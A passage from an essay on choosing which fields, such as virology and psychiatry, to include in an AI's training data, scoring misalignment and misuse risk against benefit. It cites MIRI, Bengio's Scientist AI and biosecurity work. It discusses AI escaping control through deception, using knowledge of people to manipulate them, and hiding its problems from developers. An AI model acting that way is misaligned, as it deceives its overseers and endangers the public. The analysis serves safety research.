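Capability matters most for α. A weak model can do little harm with what it knows about people, and MIRI cites GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, as an AI that is "genuinely not smart enough to kill you." α might be close to zero for a model like that. Bengio and colleagues expect the risk to grow with capability in two ways. Skills such as deception and hacking make it more likely that an AI could escape human control, and skills such as weapon design make the result worse if it does. The first would raise α, and the second would raise γ.

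β also rises with capability, because a model that can do more of the work adds more to what an attacker could do without it. According to Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) in *ABC-Bench*, a set of tests for biological agents, language model agents increasingly perform computer-based tasks that used to require experienced biologists.

A designer should therefore not expect one choice of fields to last. When both weights are 0.4, all four fields pass the original rule. If both weights rose to 0.7 in a larger version of the same AI, only enzymes would pass, even with the same training data and scores.

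How a developer releases the model also affects the weights. Suppose managed access removes half of virology's hazard, so that virology scores 1 with both weights at 1. If the developer then publishes the parameters, nobody has to pass the checks and the score returns to −3. An open release also makes a low entanglement score less reliable, because anyone who downloads the model can train it further on human writing.

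The rest depends on what the designer believes about each risk. Bengio and colleagues separate the likelihood of a harmful event from its severity, and α combines the two for misalignment. If two designers agree about how bad a misaligned AI would be, but one thinks there is a 1% chance of building one and the other thinks 50%, their values of α will differ by a factor of 50.

A designer also has less evidence for estimating α than β. The trials with novices provide some data on β, but no comparable trial has measured how much more dangerous an AI becomes when it learns psychiatry. The lack of a measurement is no reason to think that α is small, though it could lead a designer to give more weight to the risk that has been measured.

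### How MIRI, Bengio and biosecurity researchers would weigh the risks

None of these groups has published weights, so their positions have to be inferred from what they recommend.

MIRI comes closest to the reasoning behind the rule. It treats each new skill as a burden on safety, and complains that almost nobody in the field thinks in terms of "a balance of dangerous burdens." Its list of subjects that would make an AI dangerous sooner includes human psychology but no hazardous biology. This suggests a high α and a lower β, which would favour teaching virology over psychiatry.

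But MIRI would prefer not to build the AI at all. In the rule, this corresponds to an α so high that even enzymes fail, which happens once α and β add up to 4 or more. A single number does not capture MIRI's reasons very well, because much of the risk MIRI describes comes from how capable the AI is and would remain whichever fields the designer chose.

Bengio aims to lower α with the Scientist AI, the predictor without goals described earlier. LawZero, a nonprofit he helps to lead, is developing it. If the method worked, developers would not need to withhold psychology, and entanglement would matter much less. This case is close to the second set of weights in the first table, which admits every field except virology.

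The method does little about β, as its developers acknowledge. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) states that the safety argument does not by itself cover deliberate misuse or larger agentic systems built on top of the predictor. Bengio and colleagues warned in 2025 that someone could turn a Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and telling it what happened. They called for security measures and regulation as well as technical safeguards.

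Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues at LawZero also conclude in *The Scientist AI* that access will have to be restricted and regulated. But they are optimistic that a safe public version might need only two restrictions. Users could ask only about facts, and could not ask how a person or other agent would behave, for example what an expert would do in their position. A second copy of the AI would screen out these questions and any whose answers were likely to cause significant harm. The rule on questions about behaviour would also limit what users could learn about people, although the AI would still have that knowledge.

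If the method failed without anyone noticing, the designer would have used the wrong weights. The three fields admitted at α = 0.1 and β = 1 have a combined entanglement of 16, so the designer would have given a misaligned AI nearly everything on the list that could help it manipulate people.

Biosecurity researchers focus on β and say little about α, probably because they specialise in misuse. They also seldom propose leaving out a whole field. Bloomfield and colleagues would restrict a small amount of viral data and leave almost everything else open, in effect splitting virology and controlling access to the hazardous part. GovAI considers data filtering less robust against powerful coding agents than some other measures, and recommends combining several layers of defence.

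The three positions are more compatible than the weights they give each risk suggest. A designer could train an AI by Bengio's method, leave out psychiatry in case the method failed, and restrict access to the hazardous part of virology, as biosecurity researchers advise. The main drawback would be losing the benefit of teaching it psychiatry. MIRI's objection would remain, because none of these steps limits how capable the AI becomes.

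### The vulnerable-world warning

The rule scores the risks from the AI itself, but an AI that never harmed anyone directly could still make dangerous discoveries. Hubinger warned that STEM AI could create a "vulnerable world".

The term comes from Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom imagines that anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments could not have confiscated all the materials or kept the secret for long, and a few people would have used such a bomb.

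Bostrom calls a world vulnerable if some level of technology would almost certainly devastate it unless it became much better at policing individuals and coordinating governments. He sets the bar for devastation at the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether our world is vulnerable, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is not. One of his hypothetical examples is a discovery in synthetic biology that would let individuals kill hundreds of millions of people.

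Hubinger had a different technology in mind, AI itself. He thought a STEM AI's inventions might make other advanced AIs much easier to build without making them any more likely to be aligned. STEM AI could not help with that problem, because it is supposed to be safe by never thinking about people.

He suggested that the STEM AI could concentrate on technologies that might help with alignment, such as emulating a human brain on a computer, though he thought it quite unclear whether this would be possible or useful. He also suggested that its inventions might give its owners a large enough lead to invest heavily in aligning other AIs.

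The warning affects the benefit scores. Knowledge of people might be worth more than its medical uses if it let an AI help with safety research, one of the three main purposes Bengio and colleagues intend for the Scientist AI. With both weights at 1, psychiatry would pass if that help added more than 5 points to its benefit score, and the enzyme model would fail if the inventions it led to did more than 2 points of harm.

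A similar argument applies to biology. *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* (2026), a forum post, argues that faster science will bring people closer to being able to make an extinction-level pathogen even if AIs refuse to help directly. On this view, it seems impossible to advance biology while keeping people ignorant of only the dangerous parts. If so, removing hazardous material from an AI's training data would keep that AI from supplying the knowledge, but the research it sped up could still lead people to it.

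According to the post, the two risks also conflict over timing. AI would increase biological risk from when it starts to speed up research until it is powerful enough to prevent any attack. Shortening that period would reduce the biological risk but leave less time to solve alignment.

Commenters replied that people can control more than the speed of progress, since developers could also steer AI towards defensive uses such as monitoring for new pathogens. One compared this with software, where a short head start lets defenders fix the flaws an AI has found before attackers can use them. Another thought that defence has a much less certain advantage in biology. The potential for defensive uses is a reason for a designer to score each field's benefits for defence as well as for medicine. For example, detecting viruses in sewage may deserve a higher b than its commercial value implies.

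### Catastrophic risks and hard limits

An additive rule lets a large enough benefit outweigh any hazard. With both weights at 1, virology would pass if its benefit rose above 9, however bad the worst outcome. That may be reasonable for ordinary risks, where people can learn from mistakes and compensate the victims, but nobody could do either after a catastrophe that ended civilisation.

The rule also becomes unreliable when most of the expected harm comes from a very unlikely event. Suppose an AI that knows virology would save 100,000 lives, but might cause a pandemic that killed 100 million people. The benefit outweighs the expected harm only if the chance of the pandemic is below one in 1,000. One expert puts it at one in 10,000, which means 10,000 expected deaths, and another puts it at one in 100, which means a million. Averaging their estimates gives 505,000 expected deaths, almost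 all from the more pessimistic estimate, so the decision depends on a number that neither expert can test.

The designer could instead set a hard limit, excluding any field with a hazard above 5 whatever its benefit, and apply the weighted rule only to the rest. Virology as a whole would then stay out even if the designer's β were very low, but the remainder of virology, with a hazard of 0.5, could still enter.

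Several of the proposals above include limits of this kind. Bengio and colleagues argue that when a catastrophe is possible and its likelihood is unknown, developers should follow the precautionary principle and evaluate the danger before taking the risk. They note that people have applied this principle to gain-of-function research. Their Scientist AI could also act as a guardrail for another AI by blocking any action whose estimated risk is above a threshold. In the 2026 version, the system withholds an answer if giving it would raise the predicted odds of harm by more than a set amount, however useful the answer would be.

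MIRI's rule of stopping at the first warning sign is also a hard limit. MIRI's reason is that developers who keep trying fixes until a problem disappears from view are selecting for AIs that hide their problems, and may do so without fixing the cause. A limit that developers can renegotiate whenever they reach it would have the same flaw.

A hard limit can treat fields with hazards of 4.9 and 5.1 completely differently, even though they are almost equally dangerous. A developer could also get around a limit on individual fields by dividing virology into 16 parts with a hazard of 0.5 each. Every part would pass, and the AI would still learn the whole field. The weighted rule avoids this problem because the hazards of the parts add up to the same total. A limit should therefore apply to the total hazard of a model, and to the total of any group of models that one agent can use.

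A limit on hazard alone would also leave out the interaction between the two risks. A limit of 25 on E × H would allow each of the four fields by itself. It would also allow virology together with enzymes (18), but not virology together with psychiatry (90).

The most serious difficulty is that leaving a field out can also be catastrophic. A natural pandemic could kill millions of people whom a vaccine might have saved, and an AI that had never learned virology could not help develop that vaccine. Setting limits based only on the harm an AI might cause would ignore those deaths. This is a good reason to restrict narrow slices of data rather than whole fields, and to keep the hazardous slice available under strict control for emergencies.
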